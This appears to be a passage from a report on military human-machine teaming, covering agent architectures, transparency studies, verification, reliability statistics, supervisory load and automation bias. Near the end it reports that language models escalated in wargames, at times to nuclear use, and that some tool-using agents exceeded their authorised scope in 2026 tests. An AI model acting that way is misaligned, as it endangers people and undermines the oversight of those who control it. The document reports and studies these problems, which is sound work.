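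Like TacAir-Soar, Helo-Soar can pursue several goals at once. During an attack, one goal is to carry out the mission, which includes making the approach and choosing when to fire. Another, called "follow-leader", is to stay in formation and support the leader. The agent alternates between steps that serve each goal. It can engage in a form of teamwork without a detailed model of the leader's mind because it gets most of the information it needs from the leader's position and orders.

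As with TacAir-Soar, the human pilot speaks orders over a simulated radio in a restricted grammar. Jones and colleagues present the design and its connection to the simulator as initial work. The design shows how an agent can serve both a mission and a leader, but they report no experiment with crews, so the work does not establish whether pilots would find the agent a good wingman.

A named plan lets a short order convey much more. In American football, a "play" is a short name for a pattern that every player already knows. IMPACT, an Air Force research project on controlling many uncrewed vehicles, applied the same idea to defending a base. In an appendix, Zacharias and colleagues describe how a human operator selects a play, such as escorting a vehicle, watching a road or cordoning off an area, by speaking or touching an icon. The menu leaves out options that make no sense, such as a boat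 for a location on land.

The software then looks at the available vehicles and proposes one or more plans. It shows the trade-offs between them, the route on a map, and the assumptions it has made, for instance that visibility is good and speed of arrival matters most. If the operator changes the assumed weather to cloudy, it considers vehicles with more suitable sensors. The operator can also ask when a weapon could reach a particular gate and have the answer read aloud. After the operator accepts a plan, the software controls the vehicles and displays fuel, expected arrival time and the probability of detection, using colour to show which are outside the expected range.

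Plays make a machine more predictable because the operator and the machine work from the same rough plan. They also save the operator from steering each vehicle. But a playbook covers only the situations its writers expected. An operator can also set conditions under which a play will begin later without fresh consent, which weakens the operator's role. That could be very useful for a routine patrol. For anything riskier, the operator has consented based on an imagined situation, and the real one may differ in a way the conditions don't cover.

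### How much the agent should disclose

IMPACT's displays raise the question of how much of its reasoning an agent should show, which researchers have tested more directly. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of transparency based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At level 1 the agent shows its goal, plan and current action. Level 2 adds its reasons, including the constraints it considered, and level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. A drone might report that it is descending to 2,000 feet, that the camera can't resolve the target from higher up, and that it expects a usable picture in three minutes with a probability of 80 per cent.

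Joseph Mercado, Chen and others tested the model in a study published in 2016. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with help from an agent that recommended a preferred plan and a second choice for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of disclosure. The preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight because of outside information such as the commander's intent. As the agent disclosed more, participants made better decisions about whether to accept its advice and trusted it more. They took no longer to respond and reported no greater workload.

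In another study from the same period, Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy with an agent called RoboLeader, which suggested route changes and was right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw no reasons for the suggestions, a second saw brief reasons, and a third saw brief reasons and the age of the agent's information. Brief reasons improved performance and made people less likely to accept bad suggestions, but when people also saw the age of the information, performance fell and they accepted more bad suggestions.

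These results are compatible. A reason helps if it gives the person something to check, such as "fog on the main road" when headquarters has just reported clear weather. The age of a report takes more interpretation, and a busy person may treat the extra detail as a sign of careful work. More disclosure can therefore lead people to accept more advice without judging it better, which is the beginning of automation bias. Designers should measure how often people correctly reject bad advice, because trust ratings can rise whether or not judgement improves.

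An agent's architecture determines what it can disclose to its human teammates. The records of a Soar or belief-desire-intention agent usually need translation before a busy person can use them. A language-model agent can explain its choice fluently, but the explanation may not give the real reason.

### Helping a crew that has too much to do

Reiner Onken, Axel Schulte and their colleagues at the Bundeswehr University Munich have worked on an assistant that adjusts to the crew's workload. They call the approach cognitive automation, and one of their software frameworks, COSA, used Soar as its core. In their helicopter experiments, a two-person crew flies a transport mission while its commander also directs several drones that scout the route and the landing sites, which adds to the work of an already busy crew.

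The assistant compares what the crew is doing with a model of what they should be doing at each stage of the mission. It then escalates gradually, following Onken's rules. If the crew has overlooked the most urgent task, the assistant draws their attention to it. If they still can't manage, it simplifies the situation. It takes over a task only if the crew cannot do it or the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. If the commander were absorbed in drone images while the helicopter approached a known missile site, the assistant would start with a warning and change the route only if nobody responded.

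This is the clearest use of a partner model among these systems. It can err when an experienced crew departs from the expected sequence for a good reason. Gradual escalation limits the damage, because an unnecessary warning does much less harm than an unnecessary takeover. The group tested its systems in simulators with German military pilots, who were generally willing to work with the assistance. Few pilots took part, but they knew what normal cockpit work felt like, whereas the students in Arizona had no such knowledge of flying drones.

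### Partners who learn from each other

People in a crew also change with experience, so several researchers want the machine and its human partners to learn from each other. The review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) describes this as teamwork that benefits both members.

In the best recent experiment, a person and a robot searched for victims in a simplified urban rescue task. The researchers gave some teams set interactions intended to help the partners share what they had learned. *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants who had these interactions gained more knowledge and understood the robot better than those without them, but their teams performed no better. Understanding a partner may take longer to improve performance than one experiment allows, or, as Cooke's theory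 would suggest, it may improve performance only when it changes what the partners do together.

A military version exists only as a simulation without human participants. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model a planner and a decision-support agent that are judging whether a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city would be proportionate, given that it could cut off hospital data links. The model tracks the person's expertise and workload, the agent's competence, and how far the two share a picture of the situation. It also adjusts the agent's authority, U, at a rate of:

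rate of change of U = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

T is the person's trust, S is shared situation awareness and σ is uncertainty in the environment. Maathuis and Cools set their weights at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, and start with T at 0.40, S at 0.25 and σ at 0.35. Authority therefore initially rises at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18.

In the simulation, both partners learn during the first 30 minutes, and the agent's authority rises cautiously. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce the agent's role. The agent abruptly loses its authority, and the expected military advantage turns negative. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the balance is fragile when uncertainty is high.

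The model usefully shows that a sudden loss of trust could be as disruptive as too much trust, but its numbers deserve less confidence. Authority is supposed to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, yet with trust and shared awareness at their starting values, it would still rise slightly if σ jumped from 0.35 to 1. Under the workload equation as printed, the person's workload also falls most when they do all the work by hand, the reverse of the intended effect. Maathuis and Cools call the model effective in this case, but a simulation of this sort can show only what follows from its equations. Finding out whether planners' trust behaves this way would require studying planners.

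### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers object to calling these machines teammates. In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack qualities that people rely on in each other, such as humanlike mental models and a stake in the team's success. More recently, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that designers should build powerful tools under human control, and that describing machines as partners obscures who is responsible. A soldier who thinks of a machine as a comrade may expect it to notice danger, understand the purpose of an order, or care whether anyone gets hurt. The machine may detect danger to some extent, but it has no loyalty to guide it in situations its rules don't cover.

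Defenders of the word "teammate" usually reply that it describes a job. The Arizona agent had its own role, held information that the others needed, and depended on theirs. Its partners couldn't operate it as they operated the camera. Cooke and colleagues draw the same contrast when they ask how well the agent functions in the team rather than how well it works as something to supervise. Calling the agent a tool would hide the communication failures that their experiment revealed.

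Their laboratory also found that what people believe about a partner changes how they treat it. It told ten crews that their pilot was synthetic and ten others that the pilot was a person at another site, though every pilot was an ordinary human participant. Cooke and Myers (2013) reported early on, in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, that crews seemed to ignore the supposed machine and write to it tersely. In the final results, however, the two groups sent similar numbers of messages and had almost identical team scores, 256 and 259. Crews with the supposed machine made 696 suggestions to other members, compared with 511 in the other crews, though the difference was not statistically clear overall. The crews with the supposed machine also rated their pilot more highly, were keener to work with the same pilot again, and reported less workload by the last mission.

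Cooke's group thought these people were impressed by the automation and still wanted to control it. This gives some support to the worry about misplaced trust, because the pilots who were rated higher were no better than the others. But 90 per cent of the participants in the "synthetic" crews later answered yes when asked whether they had suspected that the pilot was human. The question may have prompted that answer, and the strength of their belief is unclear. The experiment also did not compare the word "teammate" with "tool". Cohen, Demir and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describe anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to machines, as closely related to trust and little explored in this research.

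The reply is convincing for researchers, who need a word for mutual dependence. It is less convincing in wider military use, where the term covers almost any combination of people and machines. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) applies "human-machine teaming" to human operators working with semiautonomous machines, and warns that forces that don't adopt it may lose their advantage. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* uses a more neutral name for formations that combine soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles. A robot dog on patrol with infantry fits both descriptions even if it keeps no record of what any soldier needs. Training material could reasonably drop "teammate" and specify what the machine will monitor, what it will report without being asked and what it will miss.

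### From students to trained crews

The control crews were a low standard because the students in Arizona were strangers to each other and had a single day to learn a complicated task. Even the expert-led crews had two novices among their three members. No crew was made up entirely of experts, so the experiment doesn't show how far below a good crew the agent would fall.

Some differences would probably help the machine. Military crews already use standard phrases and fixed procedures, which leave less free text to interpret. Trained people may also notice sooner when a partner stops responding, and have a drill for it.

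An experienced crew relies on much that nobody says aloud, and a machine that needs everything in a message would slow it down. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command of the difficulties in pairing soldiers with AI, points out that soldiers in the best small units can recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and that the best staffs absorb their commander's style over time. A machine would join a group that already had months or years of such knowledge. If its software changed every few weeks, its partners would also have to keep relearning how it behaves.

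Trials with serving personnel have begun. Soldiers worked with a robot dog in an infantry experiment in March 2024. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) describes a 2025 series of experiments called DASH, in which airmen and companies tested AI software for managing air battles. The Air Force says the trials showed how such teams can reduce decision time and give battle managers more options. Both are advantages if the options are sound, but a team that decides faster and has more options can still make worse choices.

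Trials with serving personnel could also cover what the Arizona experiment couldn't. The same crew could work with the same agent for months and be compared with a control crew of equal experience. The final score could include every mission in which the agent stopped communicating.

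## How reliability is tested and what the tests show

Suppose the reconnaissance drone must find a red truck in a town without flying over the hospital. If its developers call it reliable, they could mean that the agent always obeys its rule about the hospital, that the rule suits the situations the drone will meet, or that the drone finds trucks and stays clear of the hospital when it flies. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one can be true while the others are false. An agent that follows its rule perfectly can still fly over the hospital if its navigation is off by 200 metres. It could also obey a bad rule, such as one that keeps it circling the hospital until it runs out of fuel. Twenty successful flights are weak evidence about the rule if none went near the hospital.

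### Proving that an agent follows its rules

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a precise requirement in every case the analysis covers. It suits belief-desire-intention agents because their beliefs, goals and intentions are separate items in the program, so a requirement can refer to them directly. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents a method based on model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program instead of a sample.

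The engineers first list the information the agent can receive. The drone might receive three yes-or-no reports: whether the hospital is ahead, whether fuel is low and whether the radio link works. That makes eight combinations at each step and over a billion sequences in ten steps. The checker runs the agent's program with one combination, then backtracks and tries the next. It can finish because many sequences lead to the same state, which it needs to examine only once. If a run breaks the requirement, the engineers can see which inputs led to it.

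An ordinary safety requirement would be □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with:

□B¬bad

The box means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes", so the agent must always believe that nothing bad is happening. Another of their requirements is for a rescue robot:

B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If a robot believes it has found a trapped person, it must eventually either believe the person is free or intend to free them. Proving this would rule out a bug in which the robot finds someone and moves on to another task.

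Dennis and colleagues deliberately limit their proofs to what the agent believes and decides. To prove that a drone never flies over a hospital, engineers would have to model the wind, the engine and the navigation signal, and users might never see the assumptions in that model. The guarantees are therefore "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

Engineers can extend the proof by stating their assumptions. Suppose the drone's estimate of its distance from the hospital is never wrong by more than 50 metres, and the drone can always turn away within 100 metres. If the agent always decides to turn when the estimate reaches 200 metres, the drone will stay clear. The model checker proves only that the agent will decide to turn. Flight tests have to support the 50-metre and 100-metre figures, and the conclusion no longer follows if either is wrong.

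This standard treats the agent much like a human pilot, whom an inquiry might ask whether they knowingly did something unsafe. It is a sensible way to judge a decision-maker, but it does not protect people in the hospital if the agent's beliefs are wrong. Those beliefs can be wrong surprisingly often. For example, most of the truck detector's alarms were false because military trucks were rare.

The method also has practical limits. Every extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so 30 inputs give over a billion at a single step. The checker may try impossible inputs, such as a full tank straight after an empty one, and report a failure that no real flight could produce. Because it includes such cases, a pass covers more situations than the real world can produce.

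Engineers can apply such a check to the agent's actual code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a tool that does this before the mission, so the check doesn't slow the agent down. The paper also suggests translating the logical requirements into ordinary language. A proof of the wrong requirement is useless, and the people who know what the drone should do may not be able to spot the error if the requirement is written in logic.

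A proof covers only the program that the engineers checked, so it may no longer apply if a Soar agent adds a rule by chunking during a flight. A language model has no separate list of beliefs for a requirement to refer to, but a designer could treat its answers as another input that might take any value, and then prove that the surrounding agent never acts on a forbidden answer. The answers the agent is allowed to act on could still be poor advice.

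The analysis can also include probabilities. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates a description of the agent into the language of PRISM, a model checker that handles chance. Engineers can then calculate how likely the drone is to run out of fuel, and the agent can run similar queries in flight to compare its options. The results depend on the probabilities supplied, which may be little more than guesses for an enemy's behaviour.

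### Whether the rules suit the situation

A model checker can't determine whether 200 metres is the right distance, or whether the drone should cross the hospital grounds to avoid hitting a helicopter. Testers need to expose the agent to a wide range of situations and ask people who know the work to judge its choices.

Testers usually start by listing the conditions that vary, such as light, weather, traffic and the type of target. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of values. Those scenarios would include snow at night but might leave out snow at night on a crowded road. They also can't be relied on to test conditions that nobody listed. For example, unexpected missile batteries shot down early TacAir-Soar aircraft, and adding more weather settings to the list would not have revealed them.

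Expert review works best when reviewers don't know whether a person or a machine made a decision, as in the CADET experiment. It also helps to have several experts judge the same decisions independently, to measure how often they agree. If two experienced pilots agree only two-thirds of the time, an agent that agrees with them equally often may be doing about as well as a person, though the same figure would look like failure without that comparison.

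Experts can also assess an architecture before anyone loads it with knowledge for a task. *Framework for Assessing AI Systems’ Cognitive Architectures* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2018) describes a method for this, developed for DARPA by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government. The method arranges the abilities of human cognition along six dimensions, covering, for example, learning strategies and kinds of reasoning. The institute applied it to 15 architectures. For Soar and ACT-R, the published charts show which abilities are in the core architecture, which have been demonstrated with an extension, and which might be possible with more investment.

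This could protect a buyer from paying for an ability that exists only in an extension, or only as a possibility. It does not measure reliability, because a mark for planning doesn't show how often the plans work. The framework also draws on a 2004 survey, so its descriptions of individual architectures may be well out of date. Rolfe and Haugh include a proposed architecture with 61 functional packages, intended to cover every ability in the framework, but a system with that many parts could fail in many places.

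### What a run of successes shows

Only trials of the complete system can show how often it succeeds. In 1997, for example, TacAir-Soar succeeded in over 95 per cent of its sorties. The number of trials limits what they can establish about reliability, even if every trial succeeds.

Suppose the drone completes 300 independent flights without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is:

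(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 flights without a failure would be about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't claim that it is zero. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of flights, so showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 flights without a failure. If one flight fails, the testers need about 470 flights instead of 300 to support the 1 per cent limit.

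Many published tests are far smaller. *AeroGen* (2026), which tests language models that write drone missions, reports five attempts for each mission and configuration, so one more success raises the rate by 20 percentage points. *AeroGen* warns that its figures are not reliability guarantees. By its statistical method, even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 57 per cent.

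The 1 per cent limit on the failure rate also depends on the flights being independent. Suppose the 300 flights were flown in 30 groups of ten, with each group sharing a road, a day and a type of target. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 flights provide roughly as much information as 55 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 5 per cent. The count may also have to restart when developers retrain the detector or change the rules, since the earlier flights tested a different system.

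Testing each part separately is cheaper but can make the system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a mission succeeds only if a drone detects a truck, tracks it, classifies it, assesses the situation, chooses a step and carries it out. If each of these six stages works 98 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the mission succeeds about 89 per cent of the time (0.98⁶).

| Success rate of each stage | One mission succeeds | Ten missions in a row succeed |
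|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 98% | 89% | 30% |
| 99% | 94% | 55% |
| 99.7% | 98% | 83% |

Real failures are rarely independent. If fog causes all six stages to fail on the same flights, the mission success rate could be as high as 98 per cent. It could also be lower than 89 per cent, because testers often measure each stage with correct inputs. A planner that works 98 per cent of the time with an accurate map may do much worse with the map the drone builds.

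If an agent detected and corrected half of its failures in time, its success rate would rise from 89 to about 94 per cent. This is a reasonable argument for giving an agent explicit expectations and a memory of what it tried, but the gain has to be estimated from measured recoveries, since a faulty self-check can also make the agent abandon missions that were going well.

### DARPA's programme on assured neuro-symbolic AI

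Engineers have no settled procedure for deciding from such evidence whether to approve a system. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, observes that current safety engineering covers deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings, usually with a human who can take over. He concludes that it does not support certifying machines that learn and act on their own in unpredictable surroundings.

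DARPA's announcement *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) called for both neuro-symbolic systems and evidence that they were trustworthy. To count as trustworthy, a system had to cope with changed conditions and deliberate attacks, come with an organised body of safety evidence, and behave predictably when judged against a specification.

The test mission was reconnaissance in a dense, busy city. A person would mark an area, and an aircraft would survey it without further help and build a shared map of friendly, hostile and neutral forces. DARPA wanted some contractors to write the algorithms, others to assemble the safety evidence or supply the test platform, and a red team to challenge the claims. It planned 18 months of tests on separate skills in simulation, 15 months to combine those skills, and a final 15 months that would end with live exercises at military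 sites.

When the red team altered a scenario, for example by changing the vehicles and how they moved, performance was supposed to fall by less than 5 per cent. DARPA also wanted a tenfold improvement over existing systems, whose accuracy at object recognition it put at 60 per cent. That accuracy can't rise tenfold, so for this measure the target makes sense only as a cut in errors from 40 to 4 per cent.

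DARPA announced in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) that it had selected the teams that September. According to Forecast International, the programme's budget grew from $9.6 million in fiscal 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million for 2026, partly because the programme moved to another budget line and probably also because it was nearly complete.

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator used in the early tests. The simulator produced more than 9,000 variations on two search tasks, with changes in snow, fog, dust, wind, foliage, flight path and camera noise. The target might be described as a red sedan with a garage to its right, so a system had to combine what the camera detected with what it had been told. Some streets were closed to the drone exactly when the target car would drive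 along them.

These 9,000 variations all used the same suburban neighbourhood, so they provide much less evidence than 9,000 independent tests would. The simulator also let teams train perception and flying separately. For perception, it supplied safe flight paths that were certain to bring the target into view. For flying, it reported the target's true location whenever the target came within a camera's frame. Training them separately is a practical way to find faults early, but good results on both would not show that a drone could find a car on a route it had chosen itself.

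One team at Monash University in Australia did test the halves together, in a system it built for the same simulator with money from the programme (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024, *NEUSIS*). The drone had five minutes to find several cars from descriptions such as "red SUV", and a car counted as found if the drone reported a position within 5 metres of the true one. The system used learned models to detect cars and a symbolic planner to decide where to search. A world model connected the two by combining sightings over time and discarding impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall.

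The baseline had a different learned detector and a standard symbolic planner. Cai and colleagues then swapped the parts to find out where the improvement came from.

| Planner | Perception | World model | Average share of cars found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | No | 29.6% |
| NEUSIS | Baseline | No | 31.7% |
| Baseline | NEUSIS | No | 36.2% |
| Baseline | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.3% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% |
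| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% |

The world model barely changed the baseline planner's success rate, but it raised the success rate of the planner designed to use it by more than 21 percentage points. This is some of the better evidence that the connections between parts can matter more than the parts themselves, a central argument for cognitive architectures.

Absolute performance was still modest. The full system missed nearly four cars in ten, and about 31 per cent of the reports it made during flight were wrong. It also started with a correct map of walls, trees and roads, which a drone over a damaged or unfamiliar town wouldn't have.

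Tests on non-military tasks suggest where this combination helps most. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) compares neural and neuro-symbolic models on accuracy, resistance to attack, and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In one set of tasks with handwritten digits, a purely neural model trained on 5 per cent of the data was right 18 per cent of the time, and its confidence was off by an average of 53 percentage points. With 25 per cent of the data, it was right 93 per cent of the time and its confidence was off by 4 points. The neuro-symbolic models did best when the task involved arithmetic or another function that the designers already knew. Much of a reconnaissance mission, such as judging hostile intent, has no known function of this kind.

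Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a project on the same kind of reconnaissance mission, acknowledges that the claims for neuro-symbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". DARPA's live exercises could still provide such an example, since the original timetable ran to about January 2027.

### Seven simulated adversaries

A US Air Force Research Laboratory project, named the "Not So Grand Challenge" for its modest budget, found mainly that results differed between scenarios. The laboratory wanted software opponents for fighter pilots in training, because human experts are scarce and scripted opponents are easy to outwit. Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot* summarises the results, which Freeman, Watz and Bennett presented in a prize-winning paper at a NATO symposium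 in 2020.

Seven AI pilots flew against a simulated opponent in more than 70 scenarios, which differed in the aircraft's starting positions, weapons and fuel. The testers scored them on 11 measures, including the ratio of kills to losses, attacks on their own side, time spent within range of the opponent's weapons, and how well they managed fuel and missiles.

After two years of development and testing, none of the seven agents was best in every scenario. Each did well in some scenarios and badly in others, and an agent could use one tactic skilfully and another poorly within the same scenario. A single average would have hidden these differences. For example, an agent that wins 90 per cent of engagements in half the scenarios and 30 per cent in the rest has an average of 60 per cent, which is far from its actual win rate in either half.

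Aptima, the company that led the research and built the test system, proposed taking advantage of the variation by having software choose the best agent for each scenario and trainee. This could work in training because the instructor knows the scenario beforehand. A commander in combat usually doesn't, and would want to know how badly an agent performs in situations it handles poorly.

Choosing the best of seven agents also exaggerates its success rate if each agent flies only a few trials. Suppose all seven are equally good and win half their engagements. If each flies a scenario ten times, the top scorer will win about seven on average, by luck. The choice therefore needs a second set of trials to confirm it. Aptima describes the selection methods as proposals, and gives no results showing that pilots learn more from them.

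Current language models are similarly uneven. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) tests them in simulation on four tasks, each with 20 episodes of two flights. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at reaching stationary targets, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 at tracking, and GPT-5 at searching for a target and then tracking it. The smaller open models often reached the target but failed to declare that they had arrived, a fault that a test of navigation alone would have missed. More than half of those flights counted as failures because of it.

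### Language models in wargames

Researchers have used wargames to study whether language models make suitable choices in a crisis, where a single decision can matter more than average performance. The results vary with the model and the game's design, and several of the best-known studies used models that are now old.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional nations. All five models they tested escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. The simulations had no human players for comparison, so they don't show whether people would have escalated less.

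In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to simulated teams run by OpenAI models. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions. Describing all the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions, which is a serious flaw if a military staff wants to use a model to play a particular adversary.

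Consistency is easier to measure than good judgement. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for free-form advice in a military crisis and scored how far the answers differed in meaning. All five gave inconsistent advice. For most models, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the model's built-in randomness did. A staff officer could therefore get different advice by phrasing the same request differently, and would have no obvious reason to suspect that the wording had changed it.

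A rule-based agent with its random choices switched off gives the same answer whenever its working memory and rules are the same. That makes it easier to test but no more likely to be right, since it can make the same mistake every time.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in 2026 by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games. This is worrying for anyone who expected newer models to be restrained by default, but some of the escalation may come from the rules of the game. People playing under the same rules would provide a better standard for judging the models. The games also tested advice and role-play, without the staff, checks and real consequences of a government decision.

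In 2026, some language-model agents with tools exceeded their authorised scope during tests. This is a more basic problem, because the agents failed to follow the rules they had been given, regardless of how sensible those rules were.

### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to compare a cognitive architecture with a learned system on the same military task. The seven-adversary trials came close, because different developers' agents flew the same scenarios, but Aptima doesn't break down the results by how the agents were built. The Monash experiment compared two combinations of learned detectors and symbolic planners. COA-GPT's developers compared it with trained neural networks, and CADET's developers compared it with human staffs.

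A fair comparison between a rule-based system and a neural network would give both the same sensors, maps and mission, and similar development budgets. Those budgets would have to include the time experts spent writing rules as well as the cost of collecting training data. An independent team would write the test scenarios and keep them secret until both systems were finished. Otherwise, the experts could write rules to fit the test as easily as a neural network could memorise it.

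The trial would also have to be large. If one system succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent, testers would need about 680 independent missions with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Simulation makes that many missions affordable. With real aircraft, testers would probably have to settle for detecting only much larger differences, or fly a smaller set of missions chosen to check whether the simulator's results hold in real flight.

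## How people oversee such systems

No set of trials covers every situation a machine will meet, so armed forces also put a person in charge of it. That person needs authority to overrule the machine, accurate information about what it is doing, enough time to think, and a working means to intervene. None of these makes up for lacking another. A supervisor with full authority can't stop the machine if the radio link is dead, and can do little more than guess with three seconds to decide, even over a perfect link.

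### One supervisor, many vehicles

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose one supervisor oversees eight patrol vehicles. Each vehicle requests a decision every four minutes, such as permission to leave its route, and the supervisor needs 25 seconds to review a request. Eight reviews take 200 of every 240 seconds, or 83 per cent of the supervisor's time. Twelve vehicles would need 300 seconds in every 240, or 125 per cent.

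Problems start well before 100 per cent, because requests bunch together. If they arrive at random at a steady average rate, and every review takes exactly 25 seconds, standard queueing theory gives these waits:

| Vehicles | Share of the supervisor's time | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 21 seconds |
| 8 | 83% | 1 minute |
| 9 | 94% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 104% | Keeps growing |
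| 12 | 125% | Keeps growing, faster |

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second covers more than a kilometre during the one-minute wait, unless it stops. With twelve vehicles, 180 requests arrive each hour, but the supervisor can review only 144. Either 36 go unanswered, or the supervisor cuts each review to 20 seconds and works without pausing.

Roboticists call the number of robots one person can manage the fan-out. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and others at Brigham Young University developed a simple formula for it in the early 2000s:

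fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long it then needs attention. Here each vehicle runs for 215 seconds between reviews that take 25 seconds, so the fan-out, or the number of vehicles one person can oversee, is 9.6, which means nine in practice.

That answer is optimistic because it leaves out the time the supervisor needs to remember what a vehicle was doing. If that takes 10 seconds, each review takes 35 seconds and the fan-out falls to six. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added such delays to the formula, along with the time robots spend waiting in the queue. The formula also uses averages, so it misses surges in requests. When a dust storm makes all eight vehicles ask for help at once, the last one waits almost three minutes.

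A developer can also raise the calculated fan-out by setting the vehicles to request human input less often, without improving their decisions. The formula counts reviews but doesn't measure whether they catch mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 22 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

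The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad because they covered types used around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, which limited its contact with headquarters and its access to the wider air picture. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

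This crew had the authority and a working means to hold fire, but it lacked information and couldn't get it in the minute available. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This would have made sense under heavy missile attack. Instead, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, or roughly 4,600 friendly flights for each missile. Real targets were similarly rare on the truck detector's road, which is why most of its alarms were false. The task force pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill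 someone.

It recommended giving crews more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training. The training may be the hardest part. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on the Army's response, later argued that crews who mostly practise routine drills can't supervise such a system meaningfully, whatever controls they have.

### Automation bias and fading attention

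Psychologists have studied the problem since the Second World War, when radar operators began missing contacts late in their shifts. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

A machine's track record also affects how well people watch it. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. The volunteers caught about a third of its failures when its reliability had stayed constant and about four-fifths when it had varied. People with no other tasks caught almost all the failures. Competing tasks, which a supervisor of eight vehicles always has, therefore seem to have mattered more than boredom.

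Recent experiments with a military theme have mostly used civilians. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission, then gave them a robot's opinion, which was random. Participants reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. Also in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, and weaker among those who knew more. This gives some reason to hope that training helps, but officers who have taken only one short course may be in the group most prone to the bias.

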